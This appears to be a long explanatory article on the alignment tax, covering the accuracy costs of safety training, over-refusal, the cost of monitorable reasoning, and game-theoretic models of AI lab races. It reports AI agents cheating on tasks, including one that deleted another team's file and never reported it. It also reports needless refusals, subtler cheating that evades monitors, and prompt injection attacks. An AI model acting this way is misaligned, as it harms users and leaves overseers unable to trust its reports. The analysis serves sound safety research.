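Huang and colleagues started with an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, and a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, that other researchers had made from it. They trained the reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, DirectRefusal, each refusal followed a short, fixed thought, while in the other, SafeChain, the refusals followed long chains of thought. They then tested the models on competition maths, other maths problems and advanced science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

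| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the remaining harmful answers, but accuracy fell another 24 points, to below that of the ordinary model before any reasoning training. The second gain in safety came with a much larger loss of accuracy than the first, although the two datasets differ in kind, not just in degree.

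The apparent cost depends on the baseline. SafeChain produces a model that is safer but weaker than the reasoning model. That model is still stronger than the ordinary model, though nearly twice as likely to give harmful answers. A company that saw reasoning training as the optional step might say it had given up some safety to gain 16 points of accuracy.

Results for two other reasoning models varied a lot. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy on the science questions by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. LIMO32B's accuracy fell by 8 points and its harmful answers rose by 1 point, which left it well inside the curve of best combinations of accuracy and safety.

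There are good reasons to doubt that frontier labs lose this much accuracy. DirectRefusal took ten minutes of training on eight chips, and SafeChain took fifteen. A lab with months available would probably accept more than this almost nonexistent development tax to reduce the enormous performance tax. The count of harmful answers also includes some mild cases. Huang and colleagues count telling a user what "the f word" is in Spanish as harmful, and few customers would give up half of a model's accuracy to prevent that.

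It is also unclear how much of the lost ability is gone permanently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends giving the weakened model more careful instructions or a few worked examples. If the ability returns, training suppressed it without erasing it, and the guide counts only this kind of loss as an alignment tax. Most other work counts any loss. Customers who ask ordinary questions get worse answers either way, but a suppressed ability should be much easier to recover.

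### Smaller, null and negative taxes

Since then, many researchers have tried to make reasoning models safer with less loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts. One group took examples of safe reasoning from an existing reasoning model. During safety training, another group froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. A third found that shorter chains of thought in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

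*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that safety training "inevitably" imposes, and notes that the attempts it covers to reduce the tax still left a slight loss. By 2026 the word "inevitably" looked too strong. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a definition that allows the tax to be zero. If *J*₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J* is its score afterwards, the tax is *J*₀ − *J* when the score drops and zero otherwise. A gain therefore counts as no tax, while Leike would call it a negative tax.

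*ReSI* (2026) reports taxes of all three kinds from a single safety method. After training, the Qwen, DeepSeek and Safin models did as well as before or better on hard science questions, and their scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by between -0.9 and +2.3 points. All four models got worse at following precise instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The fourth model, Ministral, also had larger losses in reasoning and knowledge. These figures come from single runs, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

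*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) compares its method with six others on three maths tests and one programming test. Its method lost the least performance overall, and that loss was not significant. The safety of final answers improved by about 90% on average. However, the two models tested were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Like *ReSI*, the paper also evaluates its own method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method well than to tune its competitors.

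Even with these doubts, the gap between Huang and colleagues' results and the later ones is too large to ignore. Teaching a model to refuse can halve its accuracy if done crudely, but leave it about the same if done carefully. The size of the loss therefore depends as much on the method as on any underlying conflict between safety and ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of the field, and recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

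Safety training can also change a model in unintended ways that ability tests, such as those in maths and science, would miss. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses that term for the shifts in a model's other values when developers train it towards one value. In tests on four models, methods that strengthened the intended value by similar amounts had quite different effects on the others.

### Needless refusals

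A model that refuses harmless questions is less useful, but a maths test won't reveal this because a model has no reason to refuse a maths problem. Leike cites DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike admits that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

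Extra computing power can't easily make up for a needless refusal. If a model always refuses a nurse's question about a lethal dose, generating ten answers produces ten refusals. The tax for that question is infinite under Leike's conversion, even if it is zero for almost everything else, so an average over many tasks would hide it.

Researchers often measure these refusals with XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. *ReSI*'s safety training raised the share of these questions that the Qwen model answered from 96.0% to 98.8%, and DeepSeek's from 96.4% to 98.4%. The share fell by 2.8 points for both Ministral and Safin, though each still answered more of the questions than it did after the other safety methods in the comparison. These results show that safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse more, but a change of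 2.8 points is only seven answers, which is too few to conclude that it helps.

Such questions are fairly easy, though, because anyone who reads past the alarming word can see they are harmless. They are a poor measure of what honest users lose when a model refuses information that attackers could also use.

### The price of readable reasoning

A developer that wants to be able to monitor a model's chain of thought may have to use more computing power, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls a "monitorability tax". Developers can often choose between running a large model with little reasoning and a smaller model with more. The two can have about the same ability, but the smaller one writes out more of its thinking, so it is easier to monitor but uses more computing power in total.

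OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of ability. A developer that has decided to use the extra computing power could instead use it to let the large model reason for longer, which would give somewhat better results than the smaller one. Choosing the smaller model means giving up this difference, which OpenAI describes as small. Both uses of the term fit Leike's idea that lost performance and extra computing power are two ways of expressing the same cost.

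To estimate the tax, OpenAI trained a family of models and tested them on science, maths and programming. The largest used about 100 times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. OpenAI also didn't account for the time users may spend waiting while a smaller model writes a much longer chain of thought, which for some products would matter more than the cost of computing power.

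An option that takes fewer resources is to ask the model follow-up questions after it has answered and monitor its reasoning about them. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this made misbehaviour easier to detect, and a developer needs the extra resources only for the cases it wants to examine more closely.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how training on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, without anyone aiming for it. But allowing longer texts in training may reduce this benefit even when it improves performance, so a developer may eventually have to choose between easier monitoring and better performance.

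Reasoning length is an unusual setting because it isn't obvious whether more or less is safer. OpenAI found that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that as models reason more deeply, their accuracy rises but they get steadily worse at resisting attempts to make them misbehave. A developer worried about hidden plans may therefore pay for more reasoning, while one worried about users tricking the model may want less, even though that lowers accuracy.

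### Capable models that rarely cheat

Safety does not always seem to reduce capability. In the results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, the safest models on the market are not among the weakest. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, usually by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring rule without doing the job properly. In one case described in Hamza Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

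The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has run 20 models through it. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also among the most capable, cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four models with freely downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

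These numbers show that more capable models don't always behave worse. They don't measure the alignment tax, because the models differ in far more than how safe their developers tried to make them. One model could be both more capable and better behaved than another, yet still be less capable than it would have been without safety work.

Suppose one lab has better researchers and more computing power than another. Its model would score 90 on a test of ability without any safety work, but scores 80 with it. The other lab skips safety work, and its model scores 70. The first lab's model is both safer and more capable, even though safety work imposed a performance tax of 10 points. A customer comparing the two models wouldn't see that tax. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index combines nine tests. It can rank models by ability, but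 it can't show how a model would have scored if its developer had cared less about safety.

Comparing two models from one company removes some of these differences. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the improvement is probably real. It suggests that Anthropic found a better combination of safety and ability, moving the curve outward. But the new version also differs in its data, its training and perhaps its size, so we still can't tell from this comparison how much ability, if any, Anthropic gave up to reduce cheating.

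Outside researchers usually can't do better than this for frontier models, because measuring the tax within one model requires a version from before the safety training, and labs rarely release one. This is partly why most direct measurements come from open models that anyone can retrain.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. Without those instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by finding published solutions online. The strictest instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more often when told not to.

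The gap between 41.5% and 26.1% shows how measurements of the performance tax can mislead. A safety method that stopped all cheating on these tasks without changing the models' real ability would lower the pass rate by more than a third, and anyone who looked only at the pass rate would report a very large tax. Customers would lose very little, because a cheated pass doesn't give them working results. The pass rate can also understate the tax if a safer model is better at avoiding detection.

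That possibility makes the low rates for the strongest models harder to interpret. Joseph Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A very capable model could therefore look more honest than it is. Still, closing the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% would take a lot of undetected cheating.

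Cheating is only one kind of unsafe behaviour, and models rank differently on tests of other kinds. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with a success rate for attackers of about 2.5% or less. Google may have put more effort into this problem than into cheating, or the two problems may respond to different kinds of training. Either way, a single number for "the cost of safety" would combine trade-offs that developers can make separately.

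Customers also dislike agents that cheat or obey strangers' hidden instructions, so developers may recover the cost of much of the work on these two problems through sales. Low rates on these tests are therefore weak evidence about the cost of safety measures that customers don't value.

### Systems that people can't evaluate

Almost all of these measurements depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The contractors who trained InstructGPT could read two answers and choose the better one, although they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Leike points out that this approach will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. OpenAI will then need different methods, so the three months it needed to align a model with its existing methods don't show how long alignment will take in the future.

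Labs could use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance by pointing out mistakes in long programs. When Leike wrote, the tools for doing this well were still in development. A lab using these methods may have to pay for several models to examine each answer, wait while people check the examiners, and withhold a model whose work nobody can yet assess. But better judgement of difficult work would also help the lab train a more capable model, which might offset some of the expense and delay.

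Finding such methods also takes research, and Leike suggests counting the whole alignment community's effort as part of the development tax on AGI. Researchers would have to do this work only once if they found a solution that kept working however capable AI became. But if each new generation of models needed a new solution, they would have to repeat the work, and a lab's experience with one generation would be a poor guide to the next.

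Measuring the tax will get harder. To find a performance tax, judges have to score the aligned and unaligned models on the same tasks, and they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing one. Suppose both models are asked whether a new drug is safe. The unaligned model writes a confident report with a subtle error in it, and the aligned model admits that the evidence is insufficient. If the judges can't find the error, they will probably prefer the confident report and wrongly record a performance tax.

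## How rivalry pushes developers towards less safe settings

AI companies are in a race in which developers gain from being first or best and share the risk of disaster. The best setting for one lab depends on which settings the others choose.

### Two labs and two settings

Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system, and only the winner's system will matter. Each lab can be careful, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, or fast, with a 25% chance. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a lab, and anything else is worth 0. If both labs choose the same setting, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose differently, the fast lab wins with probability *w*.

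When *w* is 0.8, a lab can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 0.475 | 0.19 |
| Lab is fast | 0.60 | 0.375 |

If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and avoids disaster in 95% of those wins, so it gets 0.475. A lab that switches to fast wins 80% of the time but avoids disaster in only 75% of those wins, so it gets 0.60. If the rival is already fast, staying careful yields 0.19, while matching the rival yields 0.375. As in the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, each lab does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both choose fast and get 0.375, though both would have preferred 0.475. The chance of disaster rises from 5% to 25%.

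The size of the alignment tax determines *w*. If being careful took no extra time and lost no performance, *w* would be 0.5, and neither lab would choose to be fast. Against a careful rival, a lab does better by being fast only if 0.75*w* is more than 0.475, so *w* has to be above about 0.633. Against a fast rival, a lab does better by being careful if 0.95(1 − *w*) is more than 0.375, so *w* has to be below about 0.605. Below about 0.605, each lab does better by being careful whatever the other does, so the labs don't need to coordinate.

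Between 0.605 and 0.633, each lab does best by matching its rival. At 0.62, a lab facing a careful rival gets 0.475 by being careful and 0.465 by being fast. A lab facing a fast rival gets 0.361 by being careful and 0.375 by being fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but will each hunt rabbits if they doubt the other. Neither lab gains by switching alone when both are careful or both are fast, so trust is enough to keep both careful. With a higher tax, they also need something that stops them from cheating. The size of the tax determines whether the labs face a coordination problem and, if so, what kind.

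Trust is enough only in a very narrow range, partly because the example treats a disaster as no worse than losing. Suppose instead that both labs lose *d* in a disaster, whoever causes it. With *w* back at 0.8, being fast against a careful rival is better only if *d* is below about 0.78. The labs are in a stag hunt when *d* is between about 0.78 and 4.6, which includes the case where a disaster is as bad as winning is good (*d* = 1). Above that range, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

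*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses this point to argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence is more feasible than people assume. In its model, two sides each choose to build or pause, and nothing changes if both pause. Building alone is tempting only if the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The leaders of several frontier labs have given estimates of the risk in that range, which implies that they should be willing to pause if they could be sure that everyone else would.

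That argument is about whether to build at all, and it is weaker for tradeoff dials, because a lab can turn a dial slightly. Suppose a lab could raise its chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 55% by accepting a 6% chance of disaster instead of 5%. This small cut in safety would be worthwhile for the lab unless a disaster was more than 7.6 times as bad as winning is good, whereas a ratio of 0.78 was enough to deter the jump to 25%. A lab that would never take the large risk may still take the small one, and once its rival has matched it, the next small cut can look just as attractive.

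### More teams, more enmity and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more general model, in which any number of teams compete and each can choose any level of safety. A team's safety level *s* is the probability that its AI works without a disaster if that team wins. Each team also has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins.

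The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is 2, the strongest possible team is 2 points ahead of the weakest, while a team gains only 1 point by giving up all safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

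In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the chance of disaster if it wins also rises by *ε*, and it wins one time in *n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

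More teams make this race more dangerous because each team expects to bear the consequences of its own recklessness less often. A team's own safety level decides the outcome half the time with two teams, but only a fifth of the time with five. More enmity between teams also increases the danger because each team gains more from beating a rival.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2:

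| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 points ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, where the second team would have to abandon safety completely to draw level. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't cut safety in response to a small gap.

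Some of these results reverse under other conditions. With two teams, if *µ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability but 42% when all capabilities are public. More teams can also slightly reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If *µ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

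The result about information also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept most of the model for two competing states but allowed the weaker one to win sometimes. How often it wins depends on the race's "decisiveness", meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. They found that public information was more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races, a state that learned its rival was far behind could relax, and this benefit outweighed the harm of learning that a rival was close.

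The atomic bomb illustrates the benefit of knowing how close a rival is to succeeding. The United States built it partly out of fear that Germany was close to having one. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), AI firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Here too, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging labs would reduce this pressure, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in whoever ran the merged lab, and the payoffs in these models leave out that concentration of power.

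### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one point of safety always takes away one point of speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made the steepness of the trade-off adjustable and asked how the price of computing power affects it. Their labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a lab spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

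performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *s* is the odds that the lab causes no disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' combined performance.

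The new parameter is *θ*, the steepness of the trade-off. If *θ* is 1, a 1% gain in performance reduces safety by about 1% unless the lab spends more on safety to make up for it. If *θ* is 0, more capable systems are no harder to make safe. *θ* can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which perform well in the market only if they are safe.

If a lab doubles its computing power and keeps the same split, the extra computing power used for safety multiplies *s* by 2^*α*, while the extra performance multiplies it by 2^(−*θβ*). Safety therefore falls if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. For example, if a lab has a 90% chance of safety and *α* and *β* are both 0.5, then *α*/*β* is 1. Doubling the lab's computing power raises the chance of safety to 91.5% if *θ* is 0.5 but lowers it to 86.4% if *θ* is 2.

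This is why Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*. When computing gets more expensive, labs buy less of it for both safety and capability. If the trade-off is steep, the danger they avoid by building weaker systems outweighs the safety research they give up. If it is shallow, a tax on chips would do harm, because it would mostly reduce the labs' safety work. Chips have been getting cheaper for decades, and when the trade-off is steep, this makes the race more dangerous even if no lab becomes more reckless.

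Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and found that the pattern held each time, but they didn't prove that it always does. Nobody has a good estimate of *θ* for frontier AI, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to tax chips. The model does show that the government would first need to find out whether safety work keeps pace when labs scale everything up together.

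A government could also make computing cheaper for one lab only. With a large enough subsidy, that lab gets so far ahead that it can be as safe as it likes, and the risk falls towards zero. But a small subsidy can make things worse, even when it goes to a lab that worries more about disaster, because its rival may cut safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If the favoured lab wanted to reach AGI sooner for its own sake, it might use its advantage to move faster instead.

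### How much faster a race goes

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

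The danger is greater when systems are more capable and improving faster, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If they avoid a catastrophe, they compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that binds every lab to the same research share, the one that would maximise their total payoff. Gan finds where each arrangement settles by calculating how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the total danger over the whole period. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month as long as it reduces this hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money a month later.

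A racing lab accepts the same month's delay only if it brings a reduction of 8.3 points. Wanting the money sooner again accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, because a lab that delays alone for a month is less likely to win the prize. Under a common rule, all labs wait equally long, so nobody's odds change.

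| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing labs that must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |

(The 16 months in the last row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

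In this model, if each racing lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing harder. If they spend the same 25% under a common rule, the risk is 4.1%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from slowing down together, so Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

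Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. By Gan's formulas, the rivals would finish in about 20 months and the restrained lab in 69, which would reduce its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. If one lab cuts its share only to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

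As in the other models, labs race less when there are fewer of them. Two labs would each spend 11% on capability research, with a 53% risk, while four or five would each spend the maximum of 95%, with an 81% risk. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. Real publication falls well short of this. Labs release findings late, keep some private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using the rest.

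The 75% is a judgement of the danger at full speed, not a finding. It comes from members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose scenario also supplied the 18 months. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose that share. Only the other side of the comparison, the 69 months and 5.8%, comes from the model.

Many people who study the question would choose a lower starting figure. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though they ask about somewhat different outcomes. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. That is still a large improvement, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest also explains less of the gap, 44% instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no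 contest of any strength makes labs settle on a 50% research share, because their impatience and their neglect of each other's losses already push them past it.

The common rule's 0.06% is also less strange than it looks. Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire computing power at the start. But a company that had almost stopped improving its models might struggle to raise money for all those chips. If computing power grew more slowly, the same research share would mean a much longer delay.

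Other simplifications could push the results either way. A lab's payoff excludes customers' payments during the takeoff period and harm to people outside the labs. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. The direction of the main result holds up well across the values Gan tried, but 69 months and 5.8% are illustrations of how large the effect could be, not forecasts.

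### Labs that can watch each other

Gan's labs also choose a research share once and keep it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that research can handle. If it exceeds that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

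The results fall into the same three groups as in the two-lab example. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they hold back without any agreement, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, both racing and pacing (deliberately slowing capability development without stopping it) are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

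Here, a "low" risk means one that is low relative to profits. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better racing together than pacing together if racing adds more to their yearly profit growth than to their yearly risk of disaster. If racing adds 10 percentage points to yearly growth and a 5% yearly risk of disaster, the firms have no dilemma because both prefer to race, but everyone else still faces the 5% risk. Firms that cared about those people's losses would be more willing to slow down.

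Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide what its internal models can do until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking away. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but in their model each team chooses only once and can use information only to judge how close the race is. When firms choose repeatedly, they can also use information to check whether a rival is holding back, and a firm gains less by speeding up if its rival will see it. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so the repeated version is probably closer to their situation.

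### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that labs calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a simple race for real money. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps.

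Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

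The design grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the prize is near, everyone is better off being unsafe when the risk of a setback is below 33%. Above 78%, safe development prevails without intervention. Han's team recommends regulation only between those two figures, where developers end up unsafe even though they would all have done better being safe.

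The experiment's payoffs were similar. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would expect 59 points each. Two who never chose it would expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played.

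Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble was not informative. One possible reason is that players didn't need to take much risk to win. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the prize with only a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10% even in the most dangerous version.

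Players in the 10% group were unsafe 64% of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and its members came from a different mix of countries. About 69% were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference.

The remaining findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. If the rival had, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. But in the planned analysis, which accounted for some pairs choosing unsafe development more often than others throughout, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent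 copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because players who prefer unsafe development get ahead by choosing it.

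There are theoretical reasons to expect a lab in second place to take desperate risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper, models races between states. In its model, a state close behind a bitter rival gambles on a risky technology, while one that is far behind or less hostile waits until it has caught up. The results of the experiment are consistent with this model but don't test it, because the experiment didn't vary how much the players disliked each other.

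The experiment also cannot show that competition makes firms less safe. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition, and unsafe development paid more in each round even without counting the prize. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, while a lab's decision to release a model involves executives, safety staff, investors and lawyers, who may restrain each other or push each other on. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, but the AI disasters people worry about would also hurt the rival and everyone else.

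## Whether cheaper safety makes the outcome safer

Research that lowers the alignment tax might not reduce risk, even if a high tax pushes labs to race. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) imagine that researchers find a way to align many, though not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and explain it to every company and government. They ask why the systems that companies deploy several years later could be just as risky as before.

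Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Chicago Booth's *Seat Belts Demonstrate the Spillover Effect* describes a 2009 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Drivers who used a new head and neck restraint had fewer serious injuries but more accidents.

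Many studies of other activities have found little or no risk compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that it can't be zero, since people would drive more carefully if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Compensation may also take years to appear, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer. But Trammell agrees that researchers who study the effects of safety measures usually find some benefit.

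### Spending safety on performance

Trager and his coauthors' model starts with a curve of the best combinations of safety and performance, like the one in the opening section. Each company picks a point on the curve by weighing the risk of disaster against the benefit of a more capable system. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. If companies changed nothing else, the risk would fall by the full amount of that improvement.

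But more performance now adds less danger than it used to, and every rival can see this. Companies therefore pursue more performance until any further increase isn't worth the danger. According to *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, this can cancel out the whole safety gain.

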